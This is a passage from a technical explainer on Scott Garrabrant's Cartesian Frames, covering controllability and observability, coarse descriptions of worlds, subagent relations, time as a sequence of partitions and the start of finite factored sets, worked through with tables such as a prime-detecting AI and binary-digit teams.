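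Now suppose that *S* is both controllable and observable. Since the agent can ensure *S*, one row lies wholly inside it, and since she can prevent *S*, another row lies wholly outside. Every column therefore has an entry inside *S* and an entry outside it, so it is mixed, which contradicts the lemma. This argument requires the table to have at least one column. If there are no environments, any claim about what happens "whatever the environment does" is vacuously true, so an agent with at least one option would control and observe every set.

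A similar argument shows that an agent can both observe and ensure *S* only if *S* is inevitable. If a row lies wholly in *S*, then every column has an entry in *S*. By the lemma, every column then lies wholly in *S*, so every world in the table is in *S*.

Someone can feel the temperature of a shower and adjust it without contradicting the theorem. A possible world covers everything that happens, so the temperature before she turns the tap and the temperature afterwards are different facts. She observes the first and controls the second. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes the theorem as a hint that frames contain something like an order in time, with observed facts coming before controlled ones.

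### The bystander and the all-powerful agent

The trade-off between control and observation is easiest to see at the extremes. Give the environment all the choices in the umbrella story, and the agent becomes a powerless bystander with one row:

| | *e*₁ | *e*₂ | *e*₃ | *e*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| watch | *ur* | *us* | *nr* | *ns* |

She can ensure only *W*, and she controls nothing. But all 16 sets of worlds are observable, because the only pair of options to splice is "watch" with itself, and the result is always "watch".

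If the agent instead makes all the choices, including the weather, the table is turned on its side and has four rows and one column. She can ensure every set except the empty one, and she controls 14 of the 16 sets, all but {} and *W*. She observes only {} and *W*, because the single column contains all four worlds and is therefore mixed for any other set.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* anticipates the objection that this is backwards, since an agent who decides everything would ordinarily count as all-knowing, and one who can do nothing would seem to observe nothing. Garrabrant answers that the theory is about choices, so the closest thing to an input is whatever the agent can condition her choices on. He distinguishes this kind of observability, which is a property of her whole set of options, from an act of looking such as turning on the Weather Channel.

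This is acceptable as a technical usage, and it can reasonably be put into ordinary words. The split into two agents implies that a fact is observable when it does not depend on the agent's choice and telling her about it in advance would give her no new options. Telling the bystander about the weather would give her none. Telling the all-powerful agent "it will rain" before she decides would make no sense as information about her environment, since she could make it sunny. She may still know that it will rain, because she has decided that it will.

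The definition of observing does not require sensors or knowledge, though the ordinary word implies them. A stone has one option in any sensible frame, so by the definition it observes everything. An observable set is informative about an agent's abilities only if her options differ both inside and outside the set, as they do for rain in the four-row table but not for the meteor.

### Describing the worlds in less detail

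So far the set of worlds has stayed fixed, apart from the addition of *m*. To change the level of description, Garrabrant and colleagues use a function *p* from a set *W* of detailed worlds to a set *V* of coarse ones. It turns a frame (*A*, *E*, ·) over *W* into a frame (*A*, *E*, ⋆) over *V*, where

*a* ⋆ *e* = *p*(*a* · *e*)

We keep the options and environments the same and replace the entry in each cell with its coarser description. If every coarse world describes at least one detailed world, *V* is a coarse version of *W*. The paper compares this to drawing neighbourhoods on a map and treating each neighbourhood as a point. A coarse world leaves a fact unsettled if the fact holds in some worlds of its neighbourhood and fails in others.

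In the paper's snack example, *p* sends both orange and apple to 2, and chocolate to 3. In the detailed version, the agent can ensure that she gets fruit, {orange, apple}, by not asking for chocolate. She cannot ensure that she gets chocolate, because it may not be available, so she does not control whether she gets fruit. The same holds in the coarse version, where she can ensure {2} but not {3}. The coarse version does not specify whether the fruit is an orange, because 2 stands for both fruits.

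In either version, she observes only the two trivial sets. In the detailed table, one column contains both orange and chocolate and another contains both apple and chocolate, so an observable set must contain all three snacks or none. We can't ask whether she observes that chocolate is available, because these worlds record only what she gets. Getting an orange because there was no chocolate is the same world as getting an orange because she didn't ask. The level of detail in the worlds therefore limits which facts can be observed, regardless of what the agent can do.

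The fifth post of Garrabrant's sequence, *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020), works out which properties are preserved in general when we move from detailed to coarse worlds. If a set *S* of detailed worlds and a set *T* of coarse worlds correspond exactly, so that they express the same fact, then *S* is ensurable if and only if *T* is, and likewise for controllable. If *S* is observable, so is *T*, because entries that match in full detail still match when we drop some of the detail, but *T* can be observable when *S* is not.

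The umbrella example is a simple illustration. If we record only whether it rains, the two rows of the agent who cannot see the weather both become "rain, sun" and merge. She is now a bystander, and the weather, which she could not observe before, is observable. We might dismiss this as the bystander oddity again, since nothing she does makes any difference in the coarse table, but the post's own example is harder to dismiss.

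### The prime detector

An AI receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. It can work out the answer, which uses a lot of energy and makes it hot, or it can answer without thinking and stay cool. It can also waste energy for no reason and then give a fixed answer. Each world has three letters: P or N for whether the number is prime or not, A or I for an accurate or inaccurate answer, and H or C for whether the AI ends up hot or cool. Its six strategies give this table:

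| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| work it out, answer correctly | PAH | NAH |
| work it out, answer incorrectly | PIH | NIH |
| say "prime" without thinking | PAC | NIC |
| say "not prime" without thinking | PIC | NAC |
| waste energy, say "prime" | PAH | NIH |
| waste energy, say "not prime" | PIH | NAH |

Primality is not observable, although it passes the column test, since every world in the left column starts with P and every world in the right column with N. Observing it would require a row for the plan "if the number is prime, say 'prime' without thinking; otherwise say 'not prime' without thinking". That row would splice two existing rows to give PAC and NAC, in which the AI is right about every number and never gets hot, but no row has these entries. Counting rows also shows this. Each column has four different entries, so observing primality would take 4 × 4 = 16 rows, more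 than the table has.

Now drop the third letter. The two ways of always saying "prime" become duplicates, as do the two ways of always saying "not prime", and four rows remain:

| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| answer correctly | PA | NA |
| answer incorrectly | PI | NI |
| say "prime" | PA | NI |
| say "not prime" | PI | NA |

Each column has two different entries, and 2 × 2 = 4, so primality is observable. Unlike the bystander, this AI has a choice whether or not the number is prime, and its answer can depend on whether it is. The machine itself is the same in both tables.

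*Functors and Coarse Worlds* explains the difference by what a conditional plan requires. When the number is prime, an AI that follows "say 'prime' if it is prime" must end in exactly the same world as one that says "prime" regardless. But only the first AI has done a calculation, so the two differ internally. They end in the same world if and only if the worlds record no trace of that difference, such as heat.

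Restricting the options while keeping the detail has a similar effect. If the AI commits itself to one of its four hot strategies, each column has two different entries left and the four rows contain every combination, so primality is observable even with temperature recorded. Adding the two cool strategies makes primality unobservable. The AI can still calculate as well as before, but observing primality would now also require it to respond to the number without heating up, which it cannot do.

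Which table to use therefore depends on the question. To find out whether the AI's answers can track primality, we should leave temperature out, because the detailed table misleadingly implies that they can't. To find out whether the AI can track primality without affecting anything else, we need to include temperature. The same problem should arise for most physical agents as the description gets finer. Someone who looks out of the window before choosing an umbrella ends up in a slightly different state from someone who doesn't look, so in a model that records every atom, she may observe almost nothing about the weather.

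So the claim that primality is an input to this AI is incomplete unless we specify which worlds we are using. The AI's outputs depend less on the description. In the detailed table, the AI controls whether it gets hot, which the coarse table can't express. In both tables, it controls whether it answers "prime", and by the correspondence result it would also do so at any other level of detail that still records its answer.

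## Splitting an agent into subagents

Garrabrant uses the word "subagent" both for the driver who has promised not to take the country road and for a footballer in a team. He claims that we should think of the two cases primarily as one relation, even though the footballer shares the team's decision with ten other people and the driver shares hers with nobody.

In both cases, the smaller agent's choice helps determine what the larger agent does. Garrabrant supports his claim partly by pointing out that one short definition covers both cases.

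### Three definitions of a subagent

Let *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·) be the smaller agent's frame and *D* = (*B*, *F*, ⋆) the larger agent's, with the same set of possible worlds. The most intuitive definition of a subagent uses a third frame, *Z*, whose "worlds" are the options in *B*. In the football case, the player is the agent of *Z*, her teammates are the environment, and each cell contains what the whole team does given one choice by her and one by them.

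If *Z* = (*X*, *Y*, ⋄), we can combine it with the team's frame to get

*D*°(*Z*) = (*X*, *Y* × *F*, •), where *x* • (*y*, *f*) = (*x* ⋄ *y*) ⋆ *f*

To fill in a cell, we look up *x* and *y* in the game to find the team's option, then look up that option under *f* to find the world. Each column is a pair because the player's environment includes both her teammates and everything outside the team. *C* is a subagent of *D*, written *C* ◁ *D*, if there is a game *Z* for which *C* and *D*°(*Z*) are the same after removing duplicates. Garrabrant and colleagues call this the currying definition, after currying in mathematics, which turns a function of several inputs into one that takes some of them and returns a function of the rest.

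The covering definition uses morphisms instead of a game. It requires that for every environment *e* in *E* there are a morphism (*g*, *h*) from *C* to *D* and an environment *f* in *F* such that *h*(*f*) = *e*. Each column of the smaller agent's table must therefore have some morphism that maps a column of the larger agent's table to it, and different columns may need different morphisms. For the footballer, each way her teammates might play gives one morphism, because once we fix what they do, each of her options determines one option for the team.

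The categorical definition, the shortest of the three, uses a frame called ⊥, whose agent picks the world. This frame has one row for each world and a single column. *C* is a subagent of *D* if every morphism from *C* to ⊥ can be written as a morphism from *C* to *D* followed by a morphism from *D* to ⊥.

This agrees with the covering definition because a morphism from *C* to ⊥ amounts to a column of *C*, and sends each option to the world it gives in that column. Factoring the morphism through *D* means reaching that column from a column of *D*, as the covering definition requires.

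To construct a game from the covering definition, let the environments of *Z* be all the morphisms from *C* to *D*, and let the outcome of option *a* against (*g*, *h*) be *g*(*a*). In the combined frame, *a* against (*g*, *h*) and *f* gives the world *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f*, which equals *a* · *h*(*f*) by the adjointness condition. Each column of the combined frame is therefore a copy of a column of *C*. The covering condition ensures that no column of *C* is missing, so the two frames are the same after removing duplicates.

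In the other direction, we start with a game and fix its environment at *y*. Sending *x* to *x* ⋄ *y* and *f* to (*y*, *f*) gives a morphism from *D*°(*Z*) to *D*. If we do this for every *y*, the morphisms cover every column of *D*°(*Z*). For a full proof, we would also have to check that merging duplicates makes no difference.

Rohin Shah left the general definition out of his summary of the sequence because he found it too unintuitive, and explained only the two special kinds of subagent described below. But the general definition does distinguish the two-road driver from the agent whose only option is worth 5, even though each counted earlier as "at least as strong" as the other. The one-option agent is a subagent of the driver because it is what she becomes if she commits to the highway. The driver is not a subagent of the one-option agent, because a morphism can reach only her cloudy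 column, where both roads give 5, which leaves the rainy and sunny columns uncovered.

The subagent relation is also transitive, so an assistant who is a subagent of the sales department is also a subagent of the whole corporation. Every agent is a subagent of itself.

### Deleting a row from the driver's table

An additive subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options. Formally, *C* is an additive subagent of *D*, written *C* ◁₊ *D*, if deleting rows from *D* gives *C*, ignoring duplicates. A single column is enough for the game *Z*, because the subagent alone determines which of the larger agent's options results.

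For the driver, *D* is the earlier table of three roads. The seaside road gives 1, 5 or 7 depending on the weather, the highway always gives 5, and the country road always gives 6.

After her promise, the game has one column and two rows, the seaside road and the highway, and the outcome is the chosen road. Combining this game with *D* gives a table with 2 rows and 1 × 3 = 3 columns, which is *D* without the row for the country road.

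The promise takes away one road and returns her to the two-road table. This means she also can no longer guarantee a 6, and she again controls nothing.

### Splitting a team by who writes which digit

A multiplicative subagent has a share of the larger agent's choice, as a player has a share of her team's. *C* is a multiplicative subagent of *D*, written *C* ◁× *D*, if there are sets *X*, *Y* and *F*, and a function that gives a world for each triple (*x*, *y*, *f*), such that, ignoring duplicates,

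*C* is (*X*, *Y* × *F*) and *D* is (*X* × *Y*, *F*)

The two frames use the same function and differ only in whether *Y*, the teammates' part, belongs to the agent or to the environment. In terms of the game, the condition requires every option of the larger agent to appear in at least one cell.

Suppose, for illustration, that Nina and Tom write a two-digit binary number. Nina writes the left digit and Tom the right, and neither sees what the other writes. Nothing else affects the result, so the team's table has four rows, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and one column. Nina's table is:

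| | Tom writes 0 | Tom writes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nina writes 0 | 00 | 01 |
| Nina writes 1 | 10 | 11 |

Both tables have four cells, and moving Tom between the agent and the environment only rearranges them. The same would be true if a stranger then wrote a third digit: the team's table would have 4 rows and 2 columns, Nina's would have 2 rows and 2 × 2 = 4 columns, and each would have 8 cells.

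In the two-digit version, the team controls 14 of the 16 sets of worlds, all except the empty set and the set of all four worlds. Nina controls only two, the set where the left digit is 0 and the set where it is 1. Tom controls the corresponding two sets for the right digit. Neither of them controls whether the digits match, although the team does.

A multiplicative subagent need not be a member of the team. We could instead divide the team's choice into the left digit and whether the two digits match:

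| | left digit is 0 | left digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| digits match | 00 | 11 |
| digits differ | 01 | 10 |

The agent in this table is also a multiplicative subagent of the team, but neither person makes that agent's choice. The split divides states rather than objects, as with the three switches in "Boundaries vs Frames."

We can split the same agent both ways. In an example from Shah, Alice either decides to cook and then picks a recipe, or decides to eat out and then picks a restaurant. If she knows three recipes and two restaurants, she has 3 + 2 = 5 options. If she commits to eating out, she becomes an additive subagent with two options, and if she commits to cooking, she becomes one with three.

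In the multiplicative split, one part of Alice decides whether to cook or eat out, and another carries out the decision. The second part must choose both a recipe in case the decision is to cook and a restaurant in case it is to eat out, so it has 3 × 2 = 6 options, more than Alice has as a whole. The extra rows don't make this part more powerful than Alice, because it doesn't control whether she eats out. The number of rows is therefore a poor guide to which of two agents is the subagent.

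### Four ways to move the line

Garrabrant and colleagues define four operations that turn one frame into another. Two of them delete rows or columns, and two move part of a choice across the line between agent and environment. Starting from *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·), they are:

| operation | starting point | new frame | result |
|---|---|---|---|
| commit | a subset *A*′ of the options | (*A*′, *E*), with the same entries | an additive subagent |
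| assume | a subset *E*′ of the environments | (*A*, *E*′), with the same entries | the same options in a restricted environment |
| externalise | a partition *P* of the options | (*A*/*P*, *P* × *E*), where *c* ⋆ (*p*, *e*) = *c*(*p*) · *e* | a multiplicative subagent |
| internalise | a partition *Q* of the environments | (*Q* × *A*, *E*/*Q*), where (*q*, *a*) ⋆ *c* = *a* · *c*(*q*) | a larger agent |

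In the table, *A*/*P* is the set of all rules *c* that pick one option from each part of *P*, and *E*/*Q* is the set of all rules that pick one environment from each part of *Q*. Swapping the two sides turns committing into assuming and externalising into internalising. The paper calls the frame with fewer columns the super-environment, although its environment has fewer possibilities.

Externalising takes three steps. First, we group the agent's options. Second, we give the choice between groups to the environment. Third, we give the remaining agent every rule that picks one option from each group. For the binary team, suppose we group the options by the left digit, as {00, 01} and {10, 11}. There are 2 × 2 = 4 rules:

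| | left digit is 0 | left digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| always write 0 | 00 | 10 |
| always write 1 | 01 | 11 |
| copy the left digit | 00 | 11 |
| write the opposite digit | 01 | 10 |

This table represents Tom as if he can see what Nina has written. We stipulated that he can't, so his actual table has only the first two rows. Both versions of Tom are multiplicative subagents of the team, but the formula always gives the version who can respond to the externalised choice. That version is useful for modelling someone who acts later, and Garrabrant represents time by externalising an agent's earlier choices. Using it is a mistake when the two people act without seeing each other's choices.

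A companion operation leaves the agent the choice between groups and moves the rule into the environment. In this example, the resulting subagent is Nina, who has two options and faces four columns, one for each way Tom might respond to her digit.

Internalising can also bring in responses that the modeller did not intend. In an example from *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the seventh post of Garrabrant's sequence, Jack, Kate and Luke vote at the same time on whether to have a party. Each world lists who votes in favour. Jack has two options and four environments, one for each combination of Kate's and Luke's votes. The post gives this table for Jack and Kate as a team:

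| | Luke votes against | Luke votes for |
|---|---|---|
| both vote for | JK | JKL |
| only Jack votes for | J | JL |
| only Kate votes for | K | KL |
| both vote against | nobody | L |

An operation called the tensor product gives this two-column table directly. We can also start from Jack's frame and internalise Kate's vote, but this produces two extra columns. To internalise her vote, we group Jack's environments by how Kate votes. Each row combines one of Jack's two options with one of Kate's two votes, which gives the right four rows. Each column is a rule for picking one environment from each group, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 columns. In one of the extra columns Luke copies Kate's vote, and in the other he votes the opposite way. Neither is possible when the votes are simultaneous, so we have to delete both columns by assuming.

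Externalising and internalising do not always undo each other, as Shah points out using rain as an example. To externalise a fact, we group the options that agree about it in every environment. In the two-row umbrella table, the agent's options agree about rain in both environments, so they form one group and externalising rain changes nothing. Internalising rain, however, gives the all-powerful agent from earlier, who also chooses the weather and has four options and a single environment.

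If we then externalise rain, we group those four options by weather. The remaining agent gets every rule that picks one umbrella choice for rain and one for sun. This is the four-row table, so the two steps have let her see the weather before she decides, which she could not do originally. If we start from the four-row table, the same steps bring us back to it, ignoring duplicates. In general, a fact is observable exactly when internalising it and then externalising it gives back the original frame.

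### Breaking any subagent relation into two steps

Some subagents are neither additive nor multiplicative. A player on a team that has made a promise has only a share of the team's choice, and the team has fewer options than it had before. The decomposition theorem in Garrabrant and colleagues shows that every subagent relation has this form, although one of the two steps may change nothing:

*C*₀ ◁ *C*₁ if and only if there is a frame *C*₂ such that *C*₀ ◁× *C*₂ and *C*₂ ◁₊ *C*₁

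For the proof, suppose *C*₀ is a subagent of *C*₁. By the currying definition, there is a game *Z* whose outcomes are options (rows) of *C*₁, and combining *Z* with *C*₁ gives *C*₀, ignoring duplicates. Let *C*₂ be *C*₁ with only the rows that appear in some cell of *Z*. Then *C*₂ is an additive subagent of *C*₁, because we only deleted rows. None of the deleted rows appear in *Z*, so combining *Z* with *C*₂ still gives *C*₀. Every row of *C*₂ appears in *Z*, so *C*₀ is a multiplicative subagent of *C*₂.

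Conversely, a multiplicative step followed by an additive one always gives a subagent, because additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents and the subagent relation is transitive.

To illustrate, suppose the binary team gives up one of its four plays, 11. Tom now writes second and can see Nina's digit, and the two agree that he will write 0 whenever she has written 1. Tom has a free choice only after a 0, so Nina's table is:

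| | Tom would write 0 after a 0 | Tom would write 1 after a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nina writes 0 | 00 | 01 |
| Nina writes 1 | 10 | 10 |

Nina is a subagent of the original four-play team. She is not an additive subagent, because the team's table has one column, and deleting rows can't turn one column into two different ones. She is not a multiplicative subagent either, because moving Tom's choice into the environment would leave every world in the table, and 11 is missing from hers. The frame between the original team and Nina, *C*₂, is the team with the plays 00, 01 and 10. *C*₂ is an additive subagent of the original team, and Nina is a multiplicative subagent of *C*₂.

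Garrabrant's example is a group of children who choose between baseball and football. Alice the footballer is part of the football team, and the football team is the group after it has ruled out baseball. He notes that these two steps may feel less natural in other cases.

The theorem rules out a third basic kind of subagent. In a comment under *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant describes the general relation as the transitive closure of the other two, meaning the relation we get by chaining them together. This supports his claim that there is a single relation better than the shortness of the definition does. But someone who thinks that commitments and teams are different things could accept the theorem and still reject the claim, treating "subagent" as a convenient name for combinations of the two.

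Garrabrant similarly proves that there is a morphism from one frame to another exactly when, ignoring duplicates, we can turn the first into the second by deleting columns and then adding rows. These two steps match the two kinds of strength described earlier.

### When two agents are subagents of each other

If a wheel is a part of a car, the car is not also a part of the wheel. Subagents don't always behave like this. Garrabrant's example is a team, Alice and Bob, that has to choose between cake and pie. The team's table has two rows, cake and pie, and one column. Alice leads the team, and she can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide:

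| | Bob would choose cake | Bob would choose pie |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses cake | cake | cake |
| Alice chooses pie | pie | pie |
| Alice lets Bob decide | cake | pie |

Alice is a subagent of the team, because her choice and Bob's together settle what the team chooses. If Alice commits to making the decision herself, the last row of her table is deleted and the two columns become identical. Merging them leaves the rows cake and pie and a single column, which is the team's table. So the team is also a subagent of Alice. Alice's frame and the team's are not equivalent, since Alice's original table has three different rows and two different columns.

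This result is less paradoxical than it sounds, because Alice and the team can ensure the same things, since each can guarantee cake and each can guarantee pie. The same holds for any two frames that are subagents of each other, provided each has at least one environment. The covering definition then gives a morphism in each direction, and the agent at the end of a morphism can ensure everything the agent at the start can.

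The case also depends on how much detail the worlds contain. Suppose they record both the dessert and who chose it. The team then has four options: cake or pie, chosen by Alice or Bob. Alice is still a subagent of the team, but the team is no longer a subagent of Alice, because she has no option that guarantees a cake chosen by Bob. Alice and the team are subagents of each other in the original case only because its worlds record nothing but the dessert.

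Garrabrant compares the third row to a mixed strategy, which in game theory chooses between ordinary strategies at random. Here, Bob acts like a coin that nobody else can see. Garrabrant conjectured informally that two finite frames are subagents of each other exactly when we can turn one into the other by adding and deleting rows of roughly this kind. He did not prove this, and he found a pair of infinite frames for which the equivalence fails.

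### A stricter alternative

A reader of the sequence with experience in category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the maps between them, pointed out that the field already has a standard notion of a part, called a subobject. By the reader's calculation, this notion is stricter than Garrabrant's relation because it requires a single morphism that sends different options to different options and covers every column of the smaller agent's table.

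The driver's promise meets this requirement because each remaining road and each kind of weather maps to itself. Nina does not meet it when she and Tom write without seeing each other. Her table has two columns and the team's has one, so no single morphism can cover both of her columns. Garrabrant's definition lets her use one morphism for each digit Tom might write. The stricter notion would therefore exclude an ordinary team member, whom Garrabrant wanted the relation to include. The reader still thought it could be useful for studying how morphisms break down into simpler ones.

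### Subagents without aims

The relation is also weak enough to include agents who are working against each other. Every agent is a subagent of ⊥, the agent who picks the world, because we can treat everything in her environment as a teammate. For example, a footballer is a subagent of her own team, and also of an imaginary agent who makes every choice for both teams and the referee. A frame with options but no environments is a subagent of every frame, since it has no columns to cover.

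The subagent relation therefore describes how two agents' choices fit together, but not whether they cooperate. The binary team's table would be the same if Nina wanted the digits to match and Tom wanted them to differ. Likewise, a subagent that makes money to help save the world has the same table as one that would wreck the world to make money. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open whether a group's members share its values, and how many members with different values a group can have before it stops acting successfully. Answering these questions requires adding preferences to the frames.

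## Ordering choices and observations in time

A frame does not explicitly represent time. In one of Garrabrant's examples, a player can cooperate only by pushing a button every day for five years, and the frame represents those five years of daily pushing as a single option.

He has proposed two ways to represent the order. In *Time in Cartesian Frames* (2020), the last post of his sequence, he keeps the frame and adds a series of partitions representing moments in time. A year later he started again without frames and defined an order based on the independent factors that each fact depends on.

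### Three digits chosen in turn

Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number together. Yosef writes the first digit, Zoe sees it and writes the second, and Yosef sees that and writes the third. Each possible world is a finished number, so there are eight worlds.

Zoe has four policies: write 0, write 1, copy the first digit, or write its opposite. Yosef chooses a first digit and one of four rules for the third: write 0, write 1, copy the second digit, or write its opposite. This gives him 2 × 4 = 8 options:

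| Yosef's first digit, then his rule for the third | Zoe writes 0 | Zoe writes 1 | Zoe copies | Zoe writes the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copy | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then opposite | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1, then copy | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
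| 1, then opposite | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

Yosef sees the second digit before he writes the third, but the second digit is not observable in this table. An observable fact never has a mixed column, and the column in which Zoe copies is mixed because it contains both 000 and 110. To observe the second digit, Yosef would need plans such as "start with 1 if the second digit is 0, and start with 0 if it is 1". This plan is contradictory when Zoe copies, because the second digit would have to both match the first and differ from it.

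Hiding the first digit from Zoe would not help. It would delete the last two columns, and the two remaining columns are not mixed. But each remaining column contains four different worlds, so Yosef would need 4 × 4 = 16 rows, and he has eight. The missing rows are plans in which his first digit depends on a second digit that Zoe has not yet written.

What Yosef can do is use the second digit when he chooses the third. To express this, Garrabrant externalises the first digit, moving it into the environment. Yosef's options form two groups of four, according to the first digit, and each rule picks one option from each group, so the remaining Yosef has 4 × 4 = 16 rows. There are 2 × 4 = 8 columns, but half are duplicates. For example, after a first digit of 0, it makes no difference whether Zoe copies or writes 0. Merging leaves one column for each way the first two digits can turn out:

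| rule after a first digit of 0 | rule after a first digit of 1 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| write 0 | write 0 | 000 | 010 | 100 | 110 |
| write 0 | write 1 | 000 | 010 | 101 | 111 |
| write 0 | copy | 000 | 010 | 100 | 111 |
| write 0 | opposite | 000 | 010 | 101 | 110 |
| write 1 | write 0 | 001 | 011 | 100 | 110 |
| write 1 | write 1 | 001 | 011 | 101 | 111 |
| write 1 | copy | 001 | 011 | 100 | 111 |
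| write 1 | opposite | 001 | 011 | 101 | 110 |
| copy | write 0 | 000 | 011 | 100 | 110 |
| copy | write 1 | 000 | 011 | 101 | 111 |
| copy | copy | 000 | 011 | 100 | 111 |
| copy | opposite | 000 | 011 | 101 | 110 |
| opposite | write 0 | 001 | 010 | 100 | 110 |
| opposite | write 1 | 001 | 010 | 101 | 111 |
| opposite | copy | 001 | 010 | 100 | 111 |
| opposite | opposite | 001 | 010 | 101 | 110 |

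Here the second digit is observable. The two columns where it is 0 allow four different pairs of entries, the two columns where it is 1 allow another four, and all 4 × 4 = 16 combinations appear as rows.

Yosef has more options after giving up part of his choice because, once the environment supplies the first digit, he needs a reply to each possible value. The original Yosef could also have made his third digit depend on both earlier digits, which would give him 2 × 16 = 32 policies. But his reply to a first digit that he never writes cannot affect the outcome, so the 32 policies merge into eight rows.

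The general definition uses two partitions of the worlds, *V* for the fact to observe and *T* for the time:

*V* is observable in *C* after time *T* if *V* is observable in External_*T*(*C*)

External_*T*(*C*) is the frame that results from externalising the facts in *T*. In the example, *T* is the first digit and *V* is the second.

A fact does not become observable just because time passes. Externalising rain leaves the two-row umbrella table unchanged, so rain is still not observable after the time when it either starts or doesn't.

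### Moments as partitions

A partition of the possible worlds can represent a moment in time if each world is a complete history. The partition groups together histories that agree on everything up to that moment. For example, before anyone writes a digit of a three-digit binary number, all eight possible numbers are in one group. The first digit splits them into two groups of four, the second into four groups of two, and the third into eight groups of one.

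In general, Garrabrant takes a sequence of partitions *T*₀, *T*₁, …, *T*ₙ, each finer than the one before. *T*₀ puts all worlds in one part, and *T*ₙ puts each world in its own part. Each partition gives an agent, *C*ᵢ = External_*T*ᵢ(*C*), and he proves that each agent is a multiplicative subagent of the one before.

*C*₁ is Yosef at all times after the first digit, rather than Yosef at one instant. Garrabrant considers this the more natural notion, but we can also recover the individual stages. The first stage is the teammate who makes up the rest of *C*₀, a Yosef who writes the first digit and nothing else.

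For illustration, we can count how many of the 2⁸ = 256 sets of worlds Yosef controls and observes from each moment onwards:

| starting point | options × environments | controllable sets | observable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the first digit | 8 × 4 | 162 | 2 |
| after the first digit | 16 × 4 | 16 | 16 |
| after the second digit | 16 × 4 | 16 | 16 |
| after the third digit | 1 × 8 | 0 | 256 |

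Nothing changes when Zoe writes her digit, because Yosef makes no choice at that point, so there is nothing new to externalise. After the third digit, he has no choices left to make.

The construction also assumes that Yosef has a perfect memory. Suppose he will forget his first digit before he writes the third. He can still choose a first digit and a rule for the third in advance, so his original table is the same as it would be if he remembered. But the later Yosef has only four rules available, because he no longer knows his first digit. Externalising gives him 16, so a modeller who wants to represent forgetting has to construct the later agent separately.

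### Why control shrinks and observation grows

The pattern in these counts holds in general. If *i* ≤ *j*, so that *T*ⱼ is the later moment, then

Ctrl(*C*ᵢ) ⊇ Ctrl(*C*ⱼ) and Obs(*C*ᵢ) ⊆ Obs(*C*ⱼ)

What the agent can ensure and what she can prevent shrink in the same way as what she controls.

Control shrinks because each option of the earlier agent can be written as a pair (*x*, *y*), where *x* is an option of the later agent and *y* is the rest of the earlier agent's choice. If *x* guarantees a set *S* whatever everyone else does, it guarantees *S* for every *y*, so the earlier agent can also guarantee *S* by choosing *x* with any *y*.

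If the original agent can observe *S*, so can the later agent. Suppose the later agent wants to follow one rule if *S* holds and another if it does not. Within each group, the two rules pick two of the original options. Because the original agent can observe *S*, it has an option that matches the first of these when *S* holds and the second when it does not. In every column, this combined option gives the same world as one of the two, and those two agree about everything that *T* settles. The combined option is therefore in the same group, so the later agent can pick it there. Picking the combined option in every group gives the later agent the rule it needs. The same argument works for any two moments in the sequence.

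Garrabrant calls time "a sort of ritual" in which an agent gives up control in exchange for being able to respond to the world. This is compatible with people gaining abilities as they grow up, because an option in a frame is a plan for everything to come. A child's options already include learning to drive and then driving somewhere. If some environments would prevent her from learning, she cannot guarantee the journey. By the theorem, the adult cannot guarantee it either, because those environments are still in the adult's table.

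The proof requires only that the partitions get finer, so it also applies to a sequence in the wrong order. For example, we could take the third digit as the first moment and the complete number as the second. Externalising the third digit gives a Yosef who observes it and still has some choice about the first digit. He controls less and observes more than the original Yosef, as the theorem requires. We therefore cannot use the theorem to check whether we have chosen the right sequence, and have to get the order from elsewhere.

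Garrabrant was unsure that this was the best treatment of time. In a comment, he suggested looking at all pairs of partitions such that some subagent could choose the first while observing the second. The most detailed pairs would show how much choice the agent must give up to observe more, and he thought this trade-off "looks a lot like time". This approach would derive the order from the table, but he did not develop it.

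### Ruling worlds out or telling them apart

Suppose the finished three-digit binary number is 011. On what Garrabrant calls the additive or updateful view of time, each digit rules out half of the remaining worlds, so the number of worlds falls from eight to four, then two, then one. On the multiplicative or updateless view, which his construction uses, all eight worlds remain. Each digit separates worlds that were previously grouped together, so the number of groups rises from one to two, then four, then eight.

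The driver's promise to avoid the country road fits the additive view, because it removes the worlds in which she takes that road.

The theorem about control depends on the multiplicative view. At the start, Yosef can prevent the last two digits from both being 1 (the set {011, 111}) by planning to end with 0, but he cannot ensure that they are both 1, because Zoe may write 0. On the additive view, we delete the worlds in which Zoe wrote 0 once she writes 1, and Yosef then controls whether both digits are 1, since this depends only on his last digit. On the multiplicative view, the columns in which she writes 0 remain, so he still cannot ensure that both are 1. He can ensure only that the last digit is 1 if the second is.

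The additive view is closer to ordinary speech, since we would say that Yosef now decides whether the number ends in 11. The multiplicative view includes what he would have done if Zoe had written something else. This matters in problems such as counterfactual mugging, where the agent's payoff depends on what she would do in a situation that did not arise. Garrabrant considers the multiplicative view better motivated but does not argue for it in the post.

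### Factors, histories and "before"

The second method begins with a set of worlds and no agent. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) was inspired by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who showed how to infer the order of causes and effects from statistics. Pearl's method takes a list of variables as given. Garrabrant objects that this list already contains a lot of information. For example, a doctor who misidentifies a symptom begins with the wrong variables. Garrabrant therefore considers every variable definable on the worlds, which means every partition of them.

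Some partitions can serve as coordinates for the rest. On a chessboard, the files (columns) and ranks (rows) are two partitions of the 64 squares, and each file shares exactly one square with each rank. In general, a factorisation of a finite set *S* is a set *B* of partitions of *S*, each with at least two parts, such that whenever one part is chosen from each partition, the chosen parts have exactly one element in common. The partitions in *B* are its factors, and *S* together with *B* is a finite factored set.

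Three further definitions use the factors:

- The history of a partition *V*, written h(*V*), is the smallest set of factors that is enough to work out *V*.
- *U* and *V* are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
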